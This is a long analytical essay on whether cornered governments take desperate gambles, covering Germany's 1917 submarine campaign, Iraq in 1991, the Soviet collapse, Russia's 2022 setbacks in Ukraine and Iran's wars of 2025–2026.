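By the end of 1916 Germany's generals no longer expected to win the First World War on land, and a British blockade was cutting off food and raw materials. The navy proposed using submarines, or U-boats, to blockade Britain in return. Under the laws of war, a warship had to stop an unarmed merchant ship and see to the crew's safety before sinking it. A U-boat that surfaced to do so was easy to ram or shell. Unrestricted submarine warfare meant sinking ships without warning, including those of neutral countries such as the United States.

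On 22 December the chief of the admiralty staff, Holtzendorff (1916), sent the army a memorandum in favour of unrestricted submarine warfare. He estimated that 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain. He expected U-boats to sink 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million in five months, and to frighten away two-fifths of the 3 million tons of neutral shipping. Britain would lose 4.2 million tons in total, or 39 per cent, and would have to sue for peace within five months. He thought a restricted campaign would achieve less than half as much. He accepted that an unrestricted one would lead to a break with the United States, but thought that American troops and money would make little difference before Britain sued for peace.

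Holtzendorff called the submarine campaign the only means of winning and wrote that Germany had "no other choice". Without it, he foresaw mutual exhaustion and a peace that would not guarantee Germany's future as a world power. Like the Japanese leaders, he considered losing great-power rank unacceptable, but he also promised "an absolute certainty of success", which they did not. If he believed that promise, he could have recommended the campaign without being willing to take an extreme risk.

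Others in the government saw the campaign as a gamble. Karl Helfferich, the vice-chancellor, warned that if this card was not a trump, Germany would be lost for centuries. Franz von Papen, the military attaché in Washington, had told the army's previous chief that Germany would lose the war if America joined its enemies. A German parliamentary inquiry recorded these warnings in a 1920 report, reprinted in *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats* (Gay, 2026). The inquiry found that most of the experts behind the navy's case were known supporters of the campaign, that none were shipping specialists, and that few people outside a small official circle saw the opposing reports.

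### The peace move that Germany abandoned

For much of 1916 Germany had encouraged President Woodrow Wilson to bring the warring countries to a conference. On 21 December he asked both sides to state their war aims. Germany's reply avoided the question. When Wilson's adviser, Colonel House, asked for the terms in confidence, the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, drafted a telegram authorizing the ambassador to disclose the main points, but it was never sent. On 8 January 1917 the military leaders agreed on the submarine campaign and on replacing the chancellor if he wouldn't cooperate. The emperor approved the campaign at Pless the next day. Bethmann Hollweg, who had long thought it disastrous, did not resist, and nobody discussed Wilson's efforts.

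Wilson renewed his offer in late January, after some of the U-boats had sailed. The navy told the chancellor that it couldn't recall them.

Six of the seven members of the inquiry concluded that Germany had missed a real chance of peace talks. The seventh protested that the others had picked facts to suit their opinions, and they did have the benefit of hindsight. Britain and its allies had just rejected a German peace proposal, so German leaders had some reason to doubt that they would get acceptable terms. But the terms they wanted were ambitious. They sought guarantees from Belgium or, failing that, the annexation of Liège. After the Allied rejection, the emperor ruled out concessions to France and Belgium and demanded control of the Flanders coast. Germany lacked an acceptable exit in large part because it refused to give up gains it had not yet secured.

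Germany's position was also improving in ways its leaders couldn't see. The inquiry noted that the US Federal Reserve Board had discouraged American banks from buying British securities, which threatened Britain's ability to pay for imports. The Russian monarchy collapsed within two months after the submarine campaign began. Unlike Japan's leaders, who were right that time was against them, Germany's may have been mistaken.

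### What the submarines achieved

Germany's U-boat gamble was not absurd. The U-boats met their target. According to Herwig's *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*, they sank an average of about 630,000 tons a month for four months and 506,000 tons in each of the next two. In April 1917 the head of the Royal Navy told an American admiral that he could see no solution.

But Britain did not sue for peace, because Holtzendorff's experts had misjudged how it would react to the losses. Four ships could carry the 15,000 tons of grain Britain needed each day, so the government could give food priority over other cargo. It requisitioned neutral ships, ploughed up grassland and mixed other flours into bread. It also introduced convoys, and only 393 of the 95,000 ships that crossed the Atlantic in convoy were lost. The United States declared war on 6 April, and by the summer of 1918, 10,000 American soldiers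 were reaching France each day.

### The sailors who refused

In March 1918 Germany gambled again with a great offensive in France, which used up its best troops. At the end of September the generals told the emperor that the war was lost, and a new government asked Wilson for an armistice. But in late October the admirals, without clearly telling the chancellor, prepared to send the High Seas Fleet into the southern North Sea to fight the larger British fleet. They hoped a battle might improve Germany's terms, and some thought the navy's honour and future required one.

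The crews believed their officers meant to sacrifice them when peace was days away. On the night of 29 October, sailors on several battleships refused to put to sea, and stokers put out the boiler fires. The admirals cancelled the operation. The mutiny spread to Kiel and then across the country, and on 9 November the emperor lost his throne.

The officers were cornered in a way that Germany as a whole was not. The country had a way out, though a bitter one, and its government was trying to take it. Ordinary sailors could expect to go home after an armistice, while the admirals faced the end of the institution to which they had given their careers. The episode fits well with Weisiger's explanation of why leaders' private wars stay limited, since the sailors who would have died in the battle learned that it was not for their benefit.

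### How the decisions compare

Neither state faced conquest when it gambled. German armies occupied enemy territory in January 1917, and the American terms of 1941 would have left Japan independent. Leaders in both countries equated survival with remaining a great power, so they saw many tolerable outcomes as ruin. German leaders may also have thought this way because they feared revolution after a poor peace, as Goemans's account of semi-democratic regimes would predict, but Holtzendorff based his argument on shipping and world power.

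Outsiders broadly foresaw both acts. Germans had publicly debated unrestricted submarine warfare since early 1915. In November 1941 Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, warned that Japan might make a do-or-die attempt to escape the embargo, even at the risk of national suicide. But Acheson thought no rational Japanese could expect anything but disaster from attacking the United States, and many Americans held the Japanese in racial contempt. These Americans were surprised mainly because they had misjudged Japan's alternatives and abilities. The target and timing were harder to foresee because any attacker has reason to hide them.

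Being cornered may have affected what these governments believed as well as the risks they would accept. Leaders who saw no other way to win had a strong motive to trust a forecast of British collapse or to believe that Americans would tire of fighting. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the wishful thinking began as early as 1914, when Germany's position was much better and Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz was already threatening a submarine blockade.

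Germany's earlier conduct offers a rough comparison. After U-boats killed Americans in 1915 and 1916, Berlin repeatedly backed down and gave Washington assurances. By 1917 its prospects on land were worse, which fits the cornered actor argument, but it also had 111 submarines, compared with a monthly average of 58 in 1916. Because Germany had become more desperate and had also built up its submarine fleet, the change in policy can't show which mattered more. In the autumn of 1918, when Germany was in far deeper trouble and had no promising plan left, its government asked for terms.

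Both cases are here because the governments gambled, so they can't show how often cornered leaders do.

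## Cases where governments under pressure held back: Iraq, the Soviet Union and Russia

Iraq had chemical weapons in 1991 but did not use them against the armies that defeated it. The Soviet Union lost its allies and then dissolved while it still had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. In the autumn of 2022, Russia lost much of the territory it had conquered in Ukraine, and its president threatened to use nuclear weapons but didn't. None of these governments was generally cautious, so it matters which risks they took and which they refused.

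### Iraq's unused chemical weapons

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition gave it until 15 January 1991 to leave. Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, had large stocks of chemical weapons and, as Buch and Sagan (2013) recall in *Why Saddam never used chemical arms*, had often used such weapons in his war with Iran in the 1980s. His army didn't use them against the coalition, even as it suffered a crushing defeat.

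The United States had warned Saddam on 9 January, when Secretary of State James Baker met the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva. Baker brought a letter to Saddam from President George H. W. Bush, published in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991). It said that Saddam and his country would "pay a terrible price" if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, destroyed Kuwait's oil fields or sponsored terrorism against the coalition. Baker added that America had the means to eliminate the Iraqi regime, according to Trench Art's *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War*. Aziz refused to take the letter home, but Time's *Last Gasps on the Negotiation Trail* describes him reading a photocopy slowly, with trembling hands, so Baghdad could easily have learned what was in it.

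Bush also offered an exit. In Time's *Excerpts from the President's letter to Saddam Hussein*, he promises that if Iraq complies fully, its armed forces will escape destruction and it can rejoin the international community. Saddam refused, so he entered the war with a way out still open. The coalition's aims were still limited. *Hope Not a Policy* explains that the UN resolutions called mainly for removing Iraqi forces and restoring Kuwait's sovereignty. Bush's secret directive of January 1991, among the White House's *National Security Directives*, recognized Iraq's borders and made replacing its leaders an American aim only if Iraq used chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, supported terrorism against the coalition or destroyed the oil fields.

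A threat of removal deters only if the coalition's aims are limited in this way. Suppose Saddam thinks he has a 90 per cent chance of keeping power if he loses Kuwait without using chemical weapons, and a 30 per cent chance if he uses them and the Americans try to overthrow him. If he cares only about power, he will hold back. But if the coalition has already announced that it will overthrow him, he might have a 5 per cent chance of survival if he holds back and a 10 per cent chance if a gas attack disrupts the advance. He will then use the weapons, because the Americans have nothing left to threaten him with.

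Saddam probably considered the exit less secure than Washington did. He couldn't read Bush's secret directive, and in mid-February Bush publicly urged Iraqis to force Saddam out.

Bush had also warned Saddam against destroying Kuwait's oil wells, but Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 of them, most in the last days of the occupation. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, points out that the United States still decided not to try to replace him. If the warning had been enough to stop the use of chemical weapons, it should have protected the wells too. Saddam may have guessed, correctly, that burning the wells would provoke the Americans less than using nerve gas would.

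Arms Control Wonk's *The Commitment Trap* (2013) summarizes the political scientist Scott Sagan's worry that officials who hint at nuclear retaliation may trap themselves into carrying it out. Bush backed away from his threat about the oil fields without much trouble, perhaps because he had never said publicly what the "terrible price" would be.

Iraq took another large risk by firing missiles at Israel. Aziz had said in Geneva that Iraq would "absolutely" do this if the coalition attacked, according to a chronology by the Institute for Palestine Studies (1991). Eight days later, the White House confirmed the attacks in its *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater Confirming Iraqi Missile Attacks* (1991). Saddam hoped that Israel would strike back and that Arab governments would then leave the coalition, but Israel stayed out. The attacks are poor evidence of desperation, because Iraq announced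 them before the war and had a reason to think they might help it win. All the missiles carried conventional explosives.

American forces captured many records of Saddam's meetings when they invaded Iraq in 2003. *Trench Art* quotes one in which Saddam, asked about chemical warheads for the missiles, agreed to use them only if Iraq were obliged to and there were "a great necessity". The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* cites another, from January 1991, in which the head of the weapons programme told him that all the chemical and biological weapons were ready. The Institute takes this as evidence that technical problems didn't hold Iraq back. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because few officials would have wanted to tell Saddam that his weapons didn't work. Iraqi officials later told UN inspectors that missile commanders had standing authority to launch chemical and biological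 warheads if a nuclear strike hit Baghdad.

Scholars who have studied the captured records disagree about how much the American threats mattered. Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, concluded that American and Israeli deterrence did very little to stop Iraq from using these weapons on Israel. The Washington Institute argues that deterrence succeeded, but for several reasons. The two views are closer than they seem, because a ruler who is saving such weapons to defend his own regime needs little deterring while the enemy is still in Kuwait.

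So by Saddam's own standard, the coalition never cornered him. The Iraq Survey Group, which investigated Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, judged that he thought his unconventional weapons had deterred the coalition from going beyond Kuwait. If he believed that, he had good reason to hold them in reserve, because using them would have brought on the invasion he wanted to prevent.

Saddam Hussein came closer to losing power in March 1991, when Shia rebels rose against him in southern Iraq. According to the Iraq Survey Group, he believed that unconventional weapons had helped to crush the revolt. This fits the cornered actor argument, but the rebels also could not retaliate. The best test would have been in 2003, when a second coalition marched on Baghdad to remove him, but by then Iraq no longer had the weapons.

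### The Soviet Union gives way

When Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in 1985, the country's economy was barely growing, and it spent a much larger share of its output on the military than the United States did. Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989, Germany united inside NATO in 1990, and the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. Soviet leaders did not start a war abroad to prevent any of this.

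In Fearon's model, a state that expects to decline this far should attack while it still can. Nuclear weapons explain why the Soviet Union didn't attack the West. In the earlier example, the motive for attacking disappeared if war would destroy half of the prize. A nuclear war would have destroyed more than the prize was worth, so attacking made no sense however likely victory was. Nuclear weapons also made decline less frightening, because nobody was going to invade the Soviet Union even if its economy fell far behind.

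Soviet troops stayed in their barracks in East Germany in 1989, and deterrence doesn't explain why. The Soviet army had crushed a revolt in Hungary in 1956 and a reform movement in Czechoslovakia in 1968 without Western intervention. Gorbachev differed from earlier leaders in what he thought the Soviet Union needed to be safe. In the early 1980s, Soviet intelligence officers abroad had orders to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. Gorbachev came to believe that no such attack was coming, which made a buffer of obedient allies much less valuable. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 and that every nation should be free to choose its own system.

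The nuclear balance had changed little in those years, but Soviet leaders' beliefs about what they would lose by giving way had changed a great deal. Comparing Gorbachev with his predecessors is therefore unusually useful for judging how much such beliefs matter. But the economy was also getting worse, and Gorbachev may have disliked violence more than they had, so the comparison can't fully isolate the effect of beliefs.

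The main Western assurances came after Gorbachev's restraint in the autumn of 1989, so they can't explain it. In February 1990 Baker told Gorbachev that NATO's jurisdiction would not move an inch eastward if a united Germany stayed in the alliance. No treaty contains a general promise of this kind, but the treaty on German unification did keep foreign troops and nuclear weapons out of the former East Germany. West Germany also paid billions of marks to help rehouse the departing Soviet soldiers. All this probably made it easier for Gorbachev to accept the loss of East Germany. Russian and Western officials still dispute what Baker's words committed NATO to, and most of the Soviet Union's former allies have since joined the alliance. A leader who studied the case today might hesitate to rely on spoken assurances.

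The Soviet government did use force at home. Its troops killed about 20 people in Tbilisi in 1989, more than 100 in Baku in 1990 and 14 in Vilnius in January 1991. The one real gamble came in August 1991, when Gorbachev and the leaders of several Soviet republics were about to sign a treaty that would have given the republics much more power. On 18 August, two days before the signing, a group including the vice-president, the defence minister and the head of the KGB had Gorbachev detained at his holiday home in Crimea. The next day they sent tanks into Moscow. If the treaty was signed, they stood to lose the centralized state they served, and probably their jobs.

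The plotters had prepared badly. Officers were reluctant to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, was leading the resistance. The coup collapsed within three days, after three protesters had died, and it hastened the Soviet break-up that the plotters were trying to stop. Like the German admirals in 1918, the plotters faced the end of their institutions, but they depended on men who were not in the same position.

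Gorbachev probably wasn't cornered while he still firmly controlled the army. He believed reform could save the Union, and he could expect to survive losing power, since the party had let Khrushchev retire on a pension in 1964. By the autumn of 1991 he could see that the state might disappear, but Yeltsin had taken much of the power Gorbachev would have needed to prevent it. Yeltsin had no reason to gamble, because the break-up left him in charge of an independent Russia.

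### Russia's defeats in the autumn of 2022

In September 2022, seven months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Ukrainian forces drove the Russian army out of most of the Kharkiv region. Glasser (2022), in *Vladimir Putin Doesn't Want Your Off-Ramp*, reports that Putin then called up several hundred thousand men, used sham referendums to annex occupied territory, and threatened to use every weapon he had, saying he wasn't bluffing. Glasser also reports that in October, after an attack on the bridge between Russia and occupied Crimea, Putin stepped up strikes on Ukrainian civilian infrastructure.

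Glasser wrote that Putin's escalation in the autumn of 2022 was what a cornered Putin looked like. But she also argued that he had relied on force in Chechnya, Georgia, Syria and Ukraine since 1999, found that it worked, and never taken an exit except to exploit a temporary ceasefire. If he escalates whether things are going well or badly, the 2022 escalation isn't evidence that being cornered made him do it.

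American officials took the nuclear threats seriously. The journalist Bob Woodward reports in *All the Presidents Men*, an extract from his book *War*, that intelligence agencies raised their estimate of the chance of nuclear use from about 5 per cent to 10 per cent and then to 50 per cent. According to ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*, the 50 per cent estimate applied if Ukraine surrounded 30,000 Russian troops in the southern city of Kherson, a condition people often omit when quoting the figure. If the chance of encirclement had been one in five, and nuclear use had been very unlikely otherwise, the overall risk would have been about 10 per cent.

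Officials also disagreed about the evidence. CIA director William Burns said in 2024 that there had been "a genuine risk" (quoted in *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons*). But Outside the Beltway's *Putin's Nuclear Gambit* quotes a statement from the time that American intelligence saw no practical sign of Putin moving closer to nuclear use. *Russian Officials Talk Nuclear War, U.S. Intelligence Says* (Bugos, 2022) reports that American officials were divided over what it meant that senior Russians had discussed using nuclear weapons.

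Ukraine never surrounded the Russian troops in Kherson. Putin at first forbade them to leave, although a withdrawal across the Dnieper River would have saved lives and equipment. American officials told the New York Times that retreat would have meant another humiliating admission of defeat, according to Mind.ua's *Putin personally forbade the russian military to retreat from Kherson*. Putin then made it harder for himself to withdraw by annexing the whole Kherson region. Khrushcheva (2022) pointed out that some Russians would now accuse any leader who gave the annexed land back of treason.

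Putin still retreated from Kherson. In November 2022, less than six weeks after he annexed the region, his commanders announced the withdrawal while he kept out of sight. The International Business Times reported that a pro-Kremlin analyst called it Russia's biggest geopolitical defeat since the Soviet collapse. Nationalists were furious, but Putin stayed in power, and the annexation proved to be a weak commitment to holding the region.

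The retreat doesn't show that the American estimate was wrong, because its condition never came true. Even against an unconditional forecast of 50 per cent, one autumn without nuclear use would be only weak evidence. Someone who at first thought 50 per cent and 5 per cent equally likely to be right would afterwards still give the higher figure about a one-in-three chance. The retreat also doesn't prove that Putin always yields to superior force. His troops could withdraw across a river, and we don't know what he would have done if they couldn't.

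Fear of NATO gave Putin another reason for restraint. Biden's national security adviser had threatened a catastrophic response to nuclear use, and Glasser heard that the options included entering the war directly. Political Violence at a Glance's *On the One-Year Anniversary of Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* argues that the same fear kept Putin from attacking the NATO countries that were openly arming Ukraine.

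### Should the West have worried about cornering Putin?

Those who wanted to leave Putin an exit believed that his defeats made the war more dangerous. According to EPIK's *Could nuclear Russia lose its war in Ukraine?* (2026), the political scientist Barry Posen said a few days after the invasion that nuclear escalation would become a possibility if the campaign began to feel like a catastrophe to Russia. Pagoulatos argued that Russia would become more likely to use weapons of mass destruction as Ukraine destroyed more of its conventional weapons. French President Emmanuel Macron said that the West must not humiliate Russia if it wanted to build an exit later, and Foreign Policy criticized him for it. At a Carnegie Endowment discussion, Polina Sinovets suggested that Putin would need some reward for leaving, perhaps in arms control, that he could present as a big victory.

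At the same discussion, Kori Schake accepted much of the warning but drew a different conclusion. She thought the risk of escalation would grow as Ukraine won more, and that Russia had no face-saving way to lose, but she opposed penalizing Ukraine for recovering its own land. Her answer shows that someone can accept the warning without supporting the policy that often accompanies it.

The historian Timothy Snyder denied that Putin could be cornered in *The Folly of "Off-Ramps"* (2022), an essay on the website of the Vienna institute IWM. Putin controlled Russian television, so if he lost in Ukraine he could declare victory and change the subject. His defeated units could walk back across the border. Snyder thought the Ukrainians were cornered instead, because they faced extermination as a people. He considered it both pointless and unjust to ask them to give up land for Putin's sake.

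Snyder was right that Russia had an exit, but he was probably too confident that Putin had one. The Star Tribune's *Fig leafs and off-ramps* describes Putin as cornered more at home than abroad, by radical nationalists who no longer believed the propaganda. Their anger over Kherson suggests that he could not fully control how Russians saw the war, though he stayed in power.

Another objection was that Putin benefited from the fear of cornering him. The columnist Andreas Kluth notes that the rat story is usually read as a veiled threat, in which Putin is a rat with nuclear weapons and nobody should corner him. If Western governments withheld weapons in response, he gained from looking desperate whether or not he was.

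The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Russia is more likely to go nuclear in Ukraine* (2024) argues that Russia is more likely to use nuclear weapons if it is winning than if it is cornered. The United States, the only country to have used nuclear weapons in war, was winning when it bombed Japan. The bombs helped it end the war sooner, dictate the terms and impress the Soviet Union, and a Russia close to victory might see similar advantages. One case from 1945, when no enemy could retaliate with nuclear weapons, is weak evidence for a forecast, but those who fear a cornered Putin can't cite any case of a cornered leader using them.

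The dispute over arms deliveries is harder to settle than either side admits. The Biden administration at first refused Ukraine modern tanks, long-range missiles and F-16 fighters, then supplied or approved them one after another during 2023 and 2024. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops invaded Russia's Kursk region. Russia didn't use a nuclear weapon after any of these steps. Critics of the delays conclude that the danger was never serious and that waiting gave Russia time to fortify its lines. But in Fearon's later model, a state may accept a long series of small losses that it would have fought to prevent if they had come all at once, so the deliveries may have been safe partly because they were slow. We can't know how Russia would have responded if all the weapons had arrived in March 2022.

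### The war in late 2026

Cole (2026), in *Map shows how Ukraine war shifted*, reports that Russia again lost more territory than it gained in September and October 2026, and that talks in Abu Dhabi in November produced only an agreement to exchange prisoners. Russia still demanded that Ukraine leave all of the Donbas, including parts that Russian troops had failed to capture.

On 17 November a Ukrainian missile strike brought down a section of the Crimean Bridge, and six days later Ukraine claimed to have sunk a Russian warship off Libya, according to the Kyiv Independent's *From Crimea to Kaliningrad* (2026). LBC's *Could the war in Ukraine be over in 2027?* (2026) reported that Russia promised a "painful response". Putin rejected a truce covering energy facilities and Black Sea shipping. On 29 November President Volodymyr Zelensky offered a ceasefire along the existing front line, which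 he called "a very big compromise", in an interview described in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine ready for ceasefire along current front line, Zelensky says*.

Such a ceasefire would leave Russia in control of about a fifth of Ukraine. A leader with that option is hard to call cornered, unless he doubts that Ukraine would keep the truce or fears what his own nationalists would do to him. Putin may also not believe that he is losing. A Ukrainian analyst told the Kyiv Independent that the Kremlin was betting that time was on its side, and one of Cole's sources thought Russia's leaders had a badly distorted view of the battlefield. The retired Australian general Mick Ryan thinks Russia is on course to lose but lists developments that could still reverse this. A leader who thinks his position may improve has much less reason to take a desperate step now.

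### Relabelling the leaders who held back

Saddam could keep Baghdad, Gorbachev thought reform would work, and Putin could order his army home, so it is fair to argue that none of them was fully cornered. But anyone who argues this today already knows that the leaders held back, and could find an exit for almost any leader by looking hard enough.

Suppose twenty leaders are in serious trouble and ten of them gamble. A researcher who believes the cornered actor argument finds an overlooked exit for eight of the ten who held back but for only two of the ten who gambled, because he searches less hard in the cases where leaders gambled. He therefore counts ten leaders as cornered, eight of whom gambled, and ten as having exits, two of whom gambled. Being cornered seems to quadruple the rate of gambling, even if all twenty leaders had the same options.

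Comparing Putin with Japan's leaders in 1941 carries the same risk. Japan had an exit on paper and counts as cornered only because its leaders had already agreed that they couldn't accept such terms. Putin has publicly described the war as a struggle for Russia's existence, so he may well have been cornered in September 2022 if the test is a leader's own view. A test based on whether a tolerable way out existed would exclude Japan, and the argument would lose one of its best examples. Putin's speeches are weaker evidence than Japan's private records, which leaves his view uncertain but doesn't show that he felt free to leave.

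Researchers can avoid much of this by classifying leaders before looking at what they did. They could collect documents from before each decision, remove names and dates, and ask readers who don't know the outcome whether the leader had an acceptable exit. This would work fairly well for obscure crises but badly for Pearl Harbor, which readers would recognize.

Newspapers from the time are a rough guide to whether Putin was cornered. The Irish Times published *Putin has backed himself into a corner* on 17 September 2022, four days before he announced the mobilization. If he was cornered, he immediately escalated with conventional forces and gave up Kherson within eight weeks. That gives some support to the claim that cornered leaders take larger risks, but none to the prediction that they use their most destructive weapons.

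The prediction also has to be specific enough to test. Posen said only that nuclear escalation would come into play, so he could claim to have been right because Russian officials discussed it, even though no nuclear weapon was used. Snyder's view is also hard to disprove. If Putin can always use television as a way out, no defeat could corner him, and Snyder could attribute any desperate act to misjudgment.

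Commentators have made new forecasts about Putin during the present fighting. In Heute's *Putin steht im fünften Jahr mit dem Rücken zur Wand* (2026), the military analyst Franz-Stefan Gady says that Putin has his back to the wall. The Ukrainian commentator Taras Zahorodnii goes further in an interview with the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал, *Россия может остаться без топлива, а НАТО*. He expects Putin's failures to push him into escalating against NATO, possibly with mass drone attacks on Estonia, Latvia or Poland, to frighten the West into concessions. Few people who use the argument name the cause, the action and the likely targets in advance, as Zahorodnii does, but he hasn't set a deadline, so his forecast can't yet be proved wrong.

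## Iran in 2025 and 2026: one government under two levels of threat

Iran's last two wars come fairly close to an experiment in which only the level of threat changes. Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025 and again from 28 February 2026. Iran had much the same weapons and enemies both times, but the second attack killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and President Donald Trump called for regime change. In 2025 Iran answered the American strikes with a single missile attack that it announced in advance. In 2026 it hit nine countries within a day and then closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil.

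### Limited retaliation in June 2025

Israel began the first war on 13 June 2025 by striking nuclear sites, air defences and missile bases. Iran had threatened to retaliate within minutes, but according to the BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War*, Iran took about 20 hours. It then fired more than 500 ballistic missiles in 12 days, according to the Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Twelve Days of Inferno*.

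The United States joined near the end and dropped 14 bombs on Iranian nuclear facilities. On 23 June Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest American base in the Middle East. Iran's security council said it had used as many missiles as the United States had used bombs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran Launches Missile Attack at Al Udeid*. Trump said Iran had told him beforehand how many shots it would take and when, according to TRT World (2025). Defenders shot down 13 of the missiles and let the other pass harmlessly. ISW's *Iran Update Special Report, June 23, 2025, Evening Edition* (2025) called the attack largely symbolic. Iran had given similar notice in 2020 before it struck an American base in Iraq, according to CBS News' *Trump says Iran gave "early notice" about counterstrikes on U.S. base*.

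Iran clearly chose to limit its attack on Al Udeid. It also fired far fewer munitions at Israel than it had planned, but ISW's *Iran Update Special Report, June 14, 2025, Morning Edition* (2025) found that this was because Israel had destroyed many of its launchers. Cicurel (2025), in *Iranian Ballistic Missile Estimates*, gives the same reason for the steep fall in launches after 17 June. The restraint that needs explaining is therefore narrower than most accounts suggest: Iran did little to the United States, spared the Gulf's cities and oil industry, and left the Strait of Hormuz open.

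### The first days of the 2026 war

On 28 February 2026 Iran began firing within hours. In the first day it targeted Israel, Jordan, Syria, Iraq and five Gulf monarchies, according to Mona Yacoubian's *Iran's War Strategy*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS. By 5 March the war had drawn in 14 countries.

Long War Journal's *Iran expands retaliation for US-Israel campaign across Arab states (February 28–March 2)* counts at least 247 ballistic missiles and 230 drones that Iran fired on the first day at the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain and Qatar alone. That is about half as many ballistic missiles as it launched in the 12 days of the earlier war. Some of the missiles and drones were aimed at American bases, but others, or debris from interceptions, hit airports, hotels and a residential tower. On 2 March Saudi Aramco shut its largest refinery after drone debris set parts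 of it on fire, and QatarEnergy stopped producing liquefied gas after a drone hit one of its plants. Armstrong (2026) estimated in *Michael Armstrong discusses how missile use has shaped the current war* that Iran had launched at least 5,400 missiles and drones by about the end of the fourth week, less than a tenth of them at Israel.

On 1 March drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. AWS confirmed on its status page that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the UAE and that another had landed close to a site in Bahrain, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-fighting systems did further harm. AWS divides each region into at least three separate zones so that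 the others can take over if one fails. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that AWS lost two of its three zones in the UAE and that several large banks suffered disruption.

A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline. In September AWS said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). Iran's Revolutionary Guards, the military force at the centre of the regime, said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it hosted American military work. AWS declined to comment on that claim. Most of the known disruption affected civilian customers.

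### Closing the strait

Iran had threatened to close the Strait of Hormuz for four decades without doing so. Ben Soodavar, who lectures in war studies at King's College London, reviews this history in Asia Times. During Iran's war with Iraq in the 1980s, more than 400 vessels came under attack in the Gulf, but Iran never tried to seal the strait. It did not do so in 1988 either, when an American warship mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. In 2011 Iran's vice-president threatened that not a drop of oil would pass through the strait if the West restricted Iranian oil exports. The restrictions took effect, but the strait stayed open. Closing it would have cost Iran its oil income and invited retaliation.

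By mid-March 2026 Iran had attacked tankers and ports, tried to lay mines and stopped most traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the strait was closed only to "those who are attacking us and their allies", according to Fortune's *Iran minister mocks Trump for begging for help on reopening Hormuz* (2026). A partial closure hurts Iran less than the total closure analysts used to imagine, because friendly buyers can still collect its oil.

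The United States bombed Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, and Trump threatened to attack every Iranian power station unless the strait reopened. Iran replied that it would "irreversibly destroy" energy facilities across the region, according to CSIS's *Visualizing Iran's Escalation Strategy* (2026). The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in early April, with Iran's government still in power and the strait still largely shut.

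### A truce and its collapse

In mid-June the two governments announced an interim agreement. The bombing stopped and the United States lifted its blockade of Iranian ports, but the agreement left open who would control the strait. Two weeks later, negotiators in Doha spent two days on shipping and Iran's frozen funds, which the agreement had supposedly settled. Iran was planning to charge ships a toll from mid-August, according to The Straits Times' *US, Iran talks conclude in Doha, focused on Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

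By then the truce was already breaking down. *Iran Claims Sole Control Of Hormuz Strait As Truce Frays* reports that an Iranian drone hit a tanker on 27 June, the United States bombed drone storage and radar sites, and Iran attacked American facilities. American officials urged ships to take a southern route through Omani waters, while Iran insisted on controlling all traffic, according to PBS's *Who launched the latest airstrikes against Iran*. In July the United States struck hundreds of targets over three nights and restored the blockade. Iran struck two more tankers, killing a sailor, and later launched a surprise attack on American forces in Jordan.

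Elwelly and Alashray (2026), in *Iran war diplomacy turns toward reopening Strait of Hormuz*, report that after a Qatari envoy visited Tehran in late August, Iran agreed to draw up conditions for restoring normal traffic through the strait. Qatar led another round of indirect talks at the start of November. CBS News' *Negotiation push for U.S.-Iran deal punctuated by threats to resume fighting* describes both sides threatening each other throughout, and American forces struck Qeshm Island, near the strait, on the night of 2 November.

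A week later, Iran was offering to reopen the strait within two days if Washington ended the war on all fronts, released Iranian assets, and lifted its oil sanctions and the blockade. Trump, whose party had just lost the midterm elections, called further strikes "quite unlikely", according to Gulf News' *Diplomatic efforts intensify to resolve US-Iran conflict over Gulf blockade*. The talks then stalled again. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that on 1 December American forces were still escorting ships through the strait, and the Revolutionary Guards had just reported that two tankers had hit mines. Three days later, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said his country was still ready for dialogue, though the other side had "attacked us three times" during earlier talks, according to the Hindustan Times' *JD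 Vance meets Qatari, Emirati officials as US seeks unified message* (2026).

### Taste for risk or different odds?

Soodavar uses prospect theory to explain the closure. He argues that Iran's leaders came to see themselves as having already lost, so they accepted risks they had refused for decades. His main evidence is a 12 March statement attributed to the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, which described every Iranian death as requiring revenge and the strait as a means of taking it. He infers that further American strikes only add to the losses Iran is taking risks to recover.

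Soodavar's explanation fits the general direction of events, but the evidence for it is thin. A public call for revenge shows how a leader wants people to see a decision, and this one came after Iran had acted. The explanation also needs to account for June 2025, when Iran kept the strait open despite having just lost commanders and nuclear sites. Perhaps the killing of the supreme leader changed the reference point when those losses hadn't. Without private records, though, it is too easy to treat whichever loss preceded the gamble as its cause.

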